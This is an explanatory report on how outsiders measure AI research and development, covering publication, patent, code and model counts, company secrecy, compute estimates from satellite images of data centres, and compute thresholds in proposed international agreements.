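# Measuring AI research, development and testing activity

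## What counts as AI research, development and testing, and who wants to see it

Measuring AI research, development and testing means gathering evidence on who builds AI systems, what resources they use, how they test them, and where the finished systems go. Governments want this evidence so that they can write rules and know when to apply them. Researchers use it to explain past progress and forecast future progress. Most of the work, though, now happens inside companies, which publish only part of what they do. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 models on a hand-picked list of notable models for 2025. For 80 of the 95, the developers released no training code.

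### From an idea to a released model

The models that attract most of this interest are general-purpose ones: programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as summarising text or writing computer code. Work on a new one begins with ideas. Someone suspects that a different mix of data, or a different way of rewarding good answers, would give a better model. Researchers try the idea on a small model and then on a bigger one, because a method that works at small scale may fail at large scale and a full-size attempt is very expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI models, separates these preparatory attempts, which developers often call derisking runs, from the final training run, which produces the version that the company releases. (A training run is one continuous use of computing power to produce or improve a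 model.)

Most of the money companies spend on compute for research and development goes on preparatory work. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on things like experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. These figures are rough because they count dollars rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of the calculation is probably higher. MiniMax's share also depends on a guess about the training cost of one model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu put anywhere between $5 million and $51 million.

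Alongside the experiments, developers collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful content. The main run, or pre-training, feeds this material to the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad abilities and little refinement. In further training, people or automatic checkers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers then build other software around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

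At this point the company may let its own staff use the system, which is called internal deployment, whether or not it ever releases the model. If it releases the model, it may give customers access through its own servers, or it may publish the weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can download and run the model. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Updates and more training usually follow.

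Most of this sequence comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts. It divides the making of a general-purpose system into six stages, starting with data, so ideas and derisking runs have no stage of their own. This is an odd gap, since much of the money goes to them. According to the report, the stages overlap and different developers sometimes carry them out.

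### Activity, capability, output and impact

Research is the search for new methods and for an understanding of why they work. Development turns methods into a particular model. Testing examines what a model can do or tends to do, and an evaluation is a structured test. Dissemination is the spread of a model, or of copies and adaptations of it, beyond its developer. In practice these activities overlap. A final training run that fails becomes an expensive experiment, and developers return to training after a bad test result. Where companies hand research tasks to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor), they use finished models to help make the next ones.

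All of these are activities, meaning work that someone or something carries out. Capability is what a model can do, and it can be a poor guide to the work behind it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have obtained highly capable models by training on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Output is what the work produces, such as papers, code and models. A company can run thousands of experiments and leave nothing for outsiders to count. Impact is the work's later effect on the world, and it is even harder to attribute to AI. Ray Perrault, one of the creators of the AI Index, said in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020) that no one really knows how much of Google's revenue comes from AI. He added that AI makes up a fairly small share of the cost of building a self-driving car, so a government that counts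 the whole investment as AI spending will overstate the amount.

An indicator is something countable that stands in for an activity outsiders cannot observe directly. For example, papers might stand in for research, and chip purchases for training runs.

### What each observer can see

Visibility is what a given outsider can learn about who develops, tests or uses AI, and where, how and why they do it. This definition is adapted from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which focuses on agents in use rather than models in development. It counts an agent as deployed even if only the organisation that built it uses it.

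The public sees what developers choose to publish and what independent testers find after a model is released. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several of the most resource-intensive recent models without disclosing their size, amount of training data or training time. Stanford HAI found that the transparency of foundation models (roughly, the large general-purpose ones) fell in 2025 after improving the year before, and its co-chairs said that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. Outsiders know least about systems that companies use only internally.

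A regulator can demand more within its own borders. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says a government needs at least mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protection for whistleblowing employees. It argues that learning of a dangerous model only at its release is too late, and that without reporting duties, officials might not know the model existed at all.

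A rival state cannot demand information, so it has to work from publications, released models and intelligence. *The Closing Window* still recommends that governments track progress abroad. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that a government that knows how close other countries are to deploying powerful systems can avoid needless competition. That seems right when the news is reassuring, but alarming news could just as well make a government hurry.

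An auditor may get more access than any of these groups and still be of little use to them. In a survey cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, auditors of algorithms almost unanimously said that companies did not want audits and that they had little means of enforcing one. Nondisclosure agreements often kept them from publishing what they found.

Insiders do not see everything either. In the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warned that frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models of their time) increasingly use AI to oversee AI. The developers' own staff may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

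### Four tests for an indicator

Any indicator has to be judged on whether it tracks the activity, whom it misses, how late it arrives, and how easily someone can game it.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, measure a model's capability, so their scores don't track how much work went into it. A developer that trained on a stronger model's answers can score about as well as one that spent years on research.

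The Ada Lovelace Institute found that Epoch AI's database of large models depends on developers publishing information about their systems. The database therefore misses unreleased models and is retrospective. A public database of AI accidents drew on news and user reports, so it tended to capture spectacular failures more than small, pervasive ones.

Yearly reports are partly out of date within months, and counts keep changing after publication. The full 2026 edition of the AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 and 35. The compilers of the underlying list keep adding models, which may explain the gap. Comparing two years requires counts from the same snapshot.

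Figures can be distorted accidentally or deliberately. Test questions end up in training data and inflate scores, and most developers neither track nor disclose this. Perrault observed that advocates of more government funding may pick figures that show underinvestment, while others pick figures that show generous spending. Jack Clark, another of the Index's creators, blamed the lack of standard units. He said that without horsepower, one carmaker could advertise 100,000 "foxpower" and another 700,000 "flypower".

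### Two companies

Suppose company A publishes 200 papers in a year and trains only small models, while company B publishes nothing and trains one very large model, with AI agents writing most of the code. Which company is more active?

Two obvious indicators give opposite answers, and each has its own faults.

| Test | Papers published | Compute of the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Does it track the activity? | Only research that the company means to publish | Development of large models, but little of A's research |
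| Whom does it miss? | B entirely | A almost entirely, and B too if it keeps the run secret |
| How late is it? | As late as writing and review make it | Until B releases the model or someone estimates the figure |
| How easily can a company game it? | By splitting one result into several papers | By dividing training among smaller runs, or by silence |

B could be doing a lot of research without reporting it. If its final run cost $100 million and it resembles the companies that Denain and Wu studied, B spent between about $440 million and $1.04 billion in total on research and development compute. At least $340 million of that went on work other than the final run, much of it experiments that no paper describes. The range is based on only three companies, but even if it is far off, B would still have a substantial research programme.

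Counting staff does not fix the comparison. If agents write most of B's code, B may employ fewer engineers than A but get more engineering done. Knowing the share of code that agents write would correct for this, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this share among the indicators that companies keep proprietary, along with how many experiments they complete and how those experiments fail.

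So A contributes more to public knowledge, but B is almost certainly the more active developer and quite possibly the more active researcher too. A regulator worried about powerful models should want to hear from B first, yet a ranking by number of publications would put B last, with a score of zero.

### From the public record to the private one

Early efforts at public measurement mostly used company A's kind of evidence because it was available. The AI Index gathered papers, benchmark results and investment figures. In 2020 Stanford HAI reported on a workshop it had held with the Index to ask whether policymakers had accurate data on AI and agreed ways of measuring it. HAI reported that it was still hard to know what was going on in AI.

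Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments should monitor AI development themselves. (Clark had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic.) They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating measurement over time to show changes. They noted that governments already monitored inflation and road traffic, but for AI convened experts now and then. They proposed that governments test deployed systems for harms, track attention and progress in research through papers and benchmarks, and assess how mature AI had become in fields that matter to policy, such as medical diagnosis or surveillance. One precedent was a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found marked differences in accuracy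 between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously instead of through occasional audits.

They advised starting with small pilot projects that answered a clear policy need, because they feared that a measurement office would otherwise produce numbers nobody in government used. Outside researchers could do part of the work, but the state should set the objectives and keep the core data.

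Under the proposal, governments would learn what an ordinary customer could learn, with some room for confidential exchange on security. It expressly did not call for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. That was reasonable in 2021, because the field routinely published its methods and results. The proposal also predicted that if governments did nothing, the information gap between state and industry would widen, surprises would lead to hurried laws, and companies would fund measurement schemes that suited themselves.

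The gap did widen on disclosure, at least. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute adopted Whittlestone and Clark's definitions that year but asked for much more. It suggested that the British government could mandate standardised disclosure, enlist the companies that rent out computing power, and impose a legal duty to report on systems above a certain level of risk. As an immediate pilot, it wanted officials to ask leading laboratories to tell them when a large training run began, which a customer could never learn.

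### Records, readers and authority

Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending on research compute in the process of going public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figures were available and useful because the companies' accounts already recorded the spending, investors had a recognised claim to see it, and Epoch AI's staff knew how to match it against estimates for particular models. The figures are still an imperfect measure, because Z.ai's covers computing services it bought from others but leaves out hardware it owned.

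Activity can be counted only if it is recorded. For research automation, meaning AI systems carrying out research and development tasks in place of people, the useful records are logs inside the company, and someone has to read them. Whittlestone and Clark wanted measurement done within government partly to build up staff with the skills for it. Regulators tend to underestimate the effort. Almost two thirds of those interviewed for a UN-backed study of sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, said they had significantly underestimated the resources required. Whoever reads the records also needs a way to check them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats access to systems and data as a separate capacity from verification of developers' claims, and a regulator can easily have access without being able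 to verify those claims.

Who has the authority to require reporting is a political question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) found that existing reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research inadequately or don't specify which indicators to report. Governments could require reporting without making the data public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that they set up confidential reporting, possibly limited to industry-wide totals.

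Monitoring AI development can threaten privacy. Reuel and colleagues give the example of monitoring devices in advanced chips, which could reveal the private development of the largest models but could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests limiting the heaviest demands to companies at or near the frontier of automated research. That would spare most of those people, but someone would first have to know which companies those are.

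## Counting papers, patents, code and models

The easiest way to measure AI research is to count what researchers have already made public. Bibliometrics, the counting and analysis of publications and their citations, can be done without any company's permission and can draw on decades of records.

In *Measuring AI Development* (2021), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed that the US government use research papers to monitor AI continuously. CSET grouped related papers into clusters to see where research was growing, then used knowledge of each subfield and its benchmark scores to judge whether the growth was producing better systems or only more papers. It tried this on re-identification (recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras), speaker recognition and image synthesis. CSET acknowledged that no part of the method was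 new. From 2010 to 2017, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had run a far more ambitious programme to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents in several languages.

### From a database to a national ranking

CSET staff merged six collections of papers for the *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, a public dashboard launched in 2022. The collections include Web of Science, the large Chinese database China National Knowledge Infrastructure, and arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Staff removed duplicates, because the same work may appear on arXiv, at a conference and in a journal. By May 2022 the merged collection held more than 270 million documents.

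To decide which papers are about AI, CSET trained a model on arXiv, where authors and editors assign every paper to categories. The model predicts which categories they would choose for any other paper, and the paper counts if they would probably choose an AI category. CSET therefore doesn't have to define AI itself, but what counts as AI changes when arXiv's authors and editors categorize papers differently. The model works only on English text, so CSET also counted papers that contained certain English or Chinese phrases. CSET acknowledges that the method includes some papers that have little to do with AI and misses some that belong.

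Sources also differ in how they sort papers by topic. CSET puts each paper only in the field that fits it best, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) can give a paper several topic labels. Stanford HAI gives machine learning as 37% of AI research in 2024, which is its share of all the labels. Its share of all the papers is 76%, based on the report's chart, which has about 196,000 machine learning papers out of roughly 258,000.

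Analysts credit papers to countries based on where the authors work. CSET and Stanford HAI count a paper once for each country where its authors' institutions are based, so a paper by two authors working in France and one working in Spain adds one to each country's total. Author lists can also give a rough count of research staff.

Classifying institutions as universities or companies also introduces errors. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, had three language models label authors' institutions and checked a sample of 100 records by hand. The models were right 86% to 91% of the time, so they added a second pass that used authors' email addresses.

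The last step is to calculate growth and shares, but the results for recent years are often wrong because databases receive papers late. Suppose a country published 50 papers last year and 60 this year, but the database has so far received only 48 of the 60. The data would show a 4% fall instead of 20% growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which now publishes the tracker, warns in its *Documentation* that recent counts are incomplete, especially for patents.

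### Two countries and four totals

Imagine two countries, Northland and Southland. In one year, Northland's researchers publish 40 papers without foreign co-authors and 30 with colleagues in a third country, Eastland, all in English. Southland's researchers publish 60 papers in English and 30 in their own language, all without foreign co-authors.

| Counting rule | Northland | Southland | First place |
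|---|---|---|---|
| English only, full credit to each country on a joint paper | 70 | 60 | Northland |
| English only, joint papers split equally between countries | 55 | 60 | Southland |
| All languages, full credit | 70 | 90 | Southland |
| All languages, joint papers split | 55 | 90 | Southland |

Northland leads under only one rule, which is close to the one the main trackers use. Full credit is reasonable for counting how many papers a country took part in, but splitting credit comes closer to measuring how much of the work it did. Full credit also makes shares hard to read. Northland has 54% of the 130 English papers here, Southland 46% and Eastland 23%, which adds up to 123%.

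The language problem mostly affects China. Stanford HAI counts only papers in English, and ETO says its publication figures rely mainly on English-language sources and miss many Chinese-language papers. The tracker's 2022 documentation listed the large Chinese database, while the current documentation warns of the gap, so China's totals from different versions may not be comparable without checking which databases each version used.

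### Patents and code

Counts of papers miss inventions that companies would rather protect than publish, and tools that engineers post online. The OECD's *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* counted papers, patents and open-source software together, using established methods for the papers and patents and machine learning to identify the AI-related code. It found that AI publications had grown by 23% a year since 2015. From 2014 to 2018, contributions to AI software grew three times as fast as contributions to other open-source software. These figures are old, but combining the sources is still useful. A jump in papers might only mean that a database has added some journals, but that explanation is much less likely if patents and code from separate sources jump too.

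Patents need their own counting rule because an owner may file the same invention in several countries and then submit corrections. ETO counts all the documents for one invention as a single patent family and credits it to the country where the owner first filed, which ETO considers a good proxy for the inventor's location. Counting every application at an office would be a much worse proxy because, according to CSET, about half of the applications filed in the United States come from abroad.

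It is hard to decide which code projects to count. Stanford HAI found about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, but only 206,880, fewer than 4%, had at least ten stars, which are bookmarks from other users. Most of the rest are personal or experimental projects that hardly anyone looks at. Stanford HAI leaves out Gitee and GitCode, other code-sharing sites that Chinese developers often use. It also now locates projects in China and Hong Kong by the places users give in their profiles instead of by internet address, because so many people there use VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

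### Who leads depends on the record

Stanford HAI's latest figures put China and the United States in a different order from one record to the next.

| Record | Year | World total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 2024 | about 258,000 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers | 2024 | 100 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 131,121 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| GitHub AI projects with ten or more stars | 2025 | 206,880 | 11.0% | 31.7% |
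| Notable models | 2025 | 102 | 35 | 59 |

Stanford HAI's count of AI papers has more than doubled from about 102,000 in 2013, but it grew only 6.3% in 2024. Maganur and Kejriwal collected 21,847 papers from arXiv's AI category for 2023, 33,061 for 2024 (a 51% rise) and 44,832 for 2025. Stanford HAI covers journals, conferences and books, where much of the work is slow to appear, while arXiv's category reflects where authors choose to post. A growth figure for AI research therefore means little unless the collection is named.

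The national shares have a bigger weakness, because Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the 2024 papers, more than twice China's share. It thinks the jump in unassigned papers probably reflects changes in the database's records. The US share of papers fell by about three percentage points that year, while its share of citations fell only from 13.0% to 12.6%. Missing addresses on American papers may therefore explain some of the apparent US decline. China's lead over the United States is probably real, since reversing it would require far more of the unassigned papers to be American than Chinese.

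China's lead in patents is far larger, but the United States receives 51.9% of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, compared with 29.8% for China. US patents may be more influential, but patent law and citation habits also differ between countries, and inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country, so citation figures are no more reliable than patent counts.

Epoch AI staff choose the models on its notable models list for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being highly cited. In the snapshot of 22 April 2026, companies alone made 93 of the 102 models for 2025, or 91.2%, and universities alone made two. The company share was almost the same in the earlier version of the list, so it is more robust than the raw counts. Companies account for only 11.5% of papers whose authors have a known affiliation.

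Even this list depends on publications. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country based on who wrote the paper that introduced it, and using citations as a criterion favours developers who publish citable work.

### When a company goes quiet

For about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could continue publishing. The release of ChatGPT changed this, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. Top AI firms began asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

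Some AI companies now publish few papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with 969 papers on generative AI, OpenAI with 64 and Anthropic with 62, after adjusting for authorship. However, Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025 has 20 from OpenAI and 14 from Google, including DeepMind. The two counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would make papers a good guide to which of the two companies is building more.

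The same study found some evidence that public AI research fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and it cites reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. It seems unlikely that Google was simply doing less research, which could also explain a fall in papers, because it ranked second in notable models the following year.

Other evidence points the same way, but less clearly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and has since fallen by 14%, which would put it near 10%. Over the same recent period, other researchers engaged more with industry-funded work. Big companies no longer seem to need the top conferences to get attention. Stanford HAI found a sharper drop among the 100 most-cited papers,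 where the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. However, it counts joint papers between companies and universities separately. Google alone had seven of the 100 papers in 2024, so at least one must have been a joint paper. Companies may be publishing fewer highly cited papers, or publishing more of them with universities.

Some big companies still publish research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that Google and Microsoft had the most papers on foundation models, ahead of Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford. The typical company had about nine papers and the typical university about eight. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked institutions by their papers on language models and found that universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University overtook companies between 2019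 and 2024. Companies can fall in rank without publishing less if other institutions' output grows faster. These counts mostly stop at 2024, so the most recent two years of frontier publishing are largely unmeasured.

Companies most consistently withhold how they built their best models. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, only four of the 102 notable models came with it. Almost half of the 2025 models, 47, were available only through the developer's programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model without seeing inside it.

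When laboratories stop reporting a figure, its trend line can become misleading without anyone noticing. The leading laboratories no longer report parameter counts (roughly, how many weights a model has), and the reported counts have stayed near a trillion for three years. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate, continued to rise, so the flat line is not evidence that models stopped growing.

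### The case for counting anyway

Most AI researchers work outside the four or five companies that governments worry about, and they still publish. Universities produce 68.1% of AI papers with a known affiliation. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The yearly total rose from 1,206 to 12,026, though one of the five conferences did not meet in 2014. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%. Published research became much more open while the makers of the leading models became more secretive, so measuring only one of these trends would give a misleading answer about whether AI is getting more open.

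Paper counts are also useful for spotting new topics. Stanford HAI counted about 34,000 papers on generative AI in 2024, roughly 13% of all AI papers, after several years of sharp growth. Officials can use public papers to learn whether researchers are moving into a topic such as speaker recognition, even if the leading companies disclose nothing, because universities and smaller firms usually work on the same problem. CSET had this use in mind in 2021, and the leading companies' secrecy has harmed it less than one might expect.

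The number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the American number fell from 64 to 46. This three-year trend is worth taking seriously, and it fits China's rising share of patents. A change over a single year is not, because the list is so short. Australia, for example, went from two papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024, which reflects the size of the list more than any change in Australian research.

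AI has also made papers easier to write. Maganur and Kejriwal cite estimates that language models helped to prepare more than 10% of recent papers in some venues. Their arXiv total more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, but nobody knows how much of that is extra research and how much is the same research split into more papers and written up faster. Conference papers were already multiplying before ChatGPT, so some of the growth reflects more research. But a paper from 2025 probably represents less work than one from 2015, even though both count equally in long-run publication charts.

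A regulator also can't use university papers to infer what companies are doing. Maganur and Kejriwal found that the number of joint papers by academics and companies was well below what it would be if authors teamed up at random, in every major subfield. Academics who work with a company may see more than they can publish, and other academics have to wait until the company releases a product.

For the leading companies, a list of models is therefore a better public record than a list of papers, as long as someone keeps adding to it and readers rely more on shares and long trends than on single counts. The list still omits models that companies never release.

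## Computing power as a trace of development, declared or hidden

A company can keep a model off every public list, but training it still requires chips, and large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Estimating compute is therefore outsiders' best chance of learning about unannounced development.

### The size of a training run

Analysts count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The compute of a training run is the product of four numbers:

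compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed of each chip × fraction of peak achieved

The fraction is always below one because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down during a long run.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35, or 3.5 × 10^19, FLOP every second if it achieves 35% of peak. At that speed, it passes 10^25 FLOP in about 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days. It passes 10^26 in 33 days and reaches about 2.7 × 10^26 in 90 days.

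Modest disagreements about the inputs move these dates a lot. At 25% of peak the cluster would need 46 days to pass 10^26, and at 50% it would need 23. Peak speed also depends on how precisely a chip stores each number. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit for comparing chips ("H100-equivalents"), performs about 10^15 FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers and almost twice as many on 8-bit ones. Analysts who agree about the chips and the dates can therefore still differ by about a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database uses the 8-bit speed, because most frontier training runs seem to use that format.

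Developers rarely publish how long a training run lasted, so analysts often have to estimate it from the trend. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

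### Estimating chips from a satellite image

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips better than the other inputs, because the heat from the chips has to be removed. Epoch AI's staff collect news reports, building permits, company statements and satellite images. In the images, they distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. While looking for one site, they often find others. A search for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, also led them to sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

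They then identify the type of cooling unit, measure it and count its fans. A statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates how much heat the units can remove. Dividing that by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting, gives the IT power, the electricity the computers draw. At a Google building in Omaha, staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

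The last step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × allowance for the rest of the equipment)

For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes 1.74 watts of IT power for every watt of the chips' rated power. A site with 174 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts each would therefore hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's staff usually don't know which chips a site contains, so they assume the kind its owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

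Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model can't estimate their power.

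As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, although the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. China's sites are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts and has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

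With these capacities, the formula gives the most each site could do. If Huawei used all of Horinger for one training run and achieved 35% of peak, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. Colossus 2 would need about a day and a half. Nobody can tell from a photograph of the roof whether the chips are training one model, running a thousand experiments or answering customers' questions.

### Compute thresholds

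A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which some duty or prohibition applies. Lawmakers have attached duties to training runs above 10^25 FLOP in Europe and 10^26 FLOP in the United States. Thresholds are attractive because a developer knows before a run starts how many chips it will use and for how long, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that the size of a run is only sometimes a useful proxy for risk.

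Some researchers want to use thresholds to halt development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four give figures. These four, all from 2025, are the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

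| Proposal | Ban on training above | Time to reach it on the 100,000-chip cluster | Ban on clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 FLOP | 8 hours | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 days | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 331 days | 10^19 FLOP a second |
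| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 331 days | 10^20 FLOP a second |

Under the speed limit that Miotti and colleagues propose, a cluster would need at least 10^8 seconds, more than three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP, even running constantly at peak speed. That would give inspectors plenty of time to find it. Under Aguirre's limit, it would need at least 116 days.

The draft treaty is much stricter. It would also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP and require monitoring of training runs from 10^22 FLOP, an amount the example cluster performs in under five minutes. Whatever the threshold, the size of a single training run can be a poor guide to the work that went into a model.

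### What the training figure misses

GPT-5 is the best-known case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had not happened with any earlier GPT model. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

The reason was a change in how developers train. Until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in the further training that follows it. Then researchers found new methods of further training for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on further training could now cut pre-training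 to $20 million and leave further training at $2 million. The dollar figures are rough. According to a note to the same passage, GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million.

OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute once the experiments are included. A regulator who watched only final runs would have seen a decline while development activity was growing. This fits Denain and Wu's finding that final runs are a small part of what companies spend on research compute.

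Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. Compute for training after pre-training may have been growing about tenfold every four months, but once it matches pre-training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

It's also unclear which computation should count toward a model's total. Developers can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Suppose the large model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the small one took 2 × 10^25. The small model is far below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP if only its own training counts, but above it if the large model's training counts too.

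Chips used for inference, which means running finished models, can also contribute to development, because a company's research agents run on the same kinds of chips that serve its customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of chips therefore understates the growth in how much agents could do, and it doesn't show how much of their work is research.

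Training also gets more efficient. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. In a year, a model that now takes the example cluster 33 days to train would take 11 days at the slow rate and 13 hours at the fast rate. Developers can therefore build better models below a fixed threshold every year, but a government that lowers its threshold has to monitor many more sites, and smaller ones.

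### Finding sites that nobody declares

Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what sites of different sizes look like from outside. The table adds the time each size would need to reach 10^25 FLOP, on the same assumptions as the worked example.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant | 3.3 days |
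| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 33 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 11 months |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 9 years |

Satellite images are the natural first filter for finding data centres because they need no permission from the country below. Koopmanschap and Barten say the images reliably show sites above 10 megawatts. Their evidence is an automatic classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis. An intelligence agency with better images might detect smaller sites, but owners could make detection harder by disguising the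 cooling.

Electricity records would show a data centre as a load that hardly changes between day and night. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and at least 137 American cryptocurrency mines also have such loads, so the records can identify possible data centres but not confirm them. A load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among those of millions of ordinary businesses. Someone also has to get the records from the utility, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in them.

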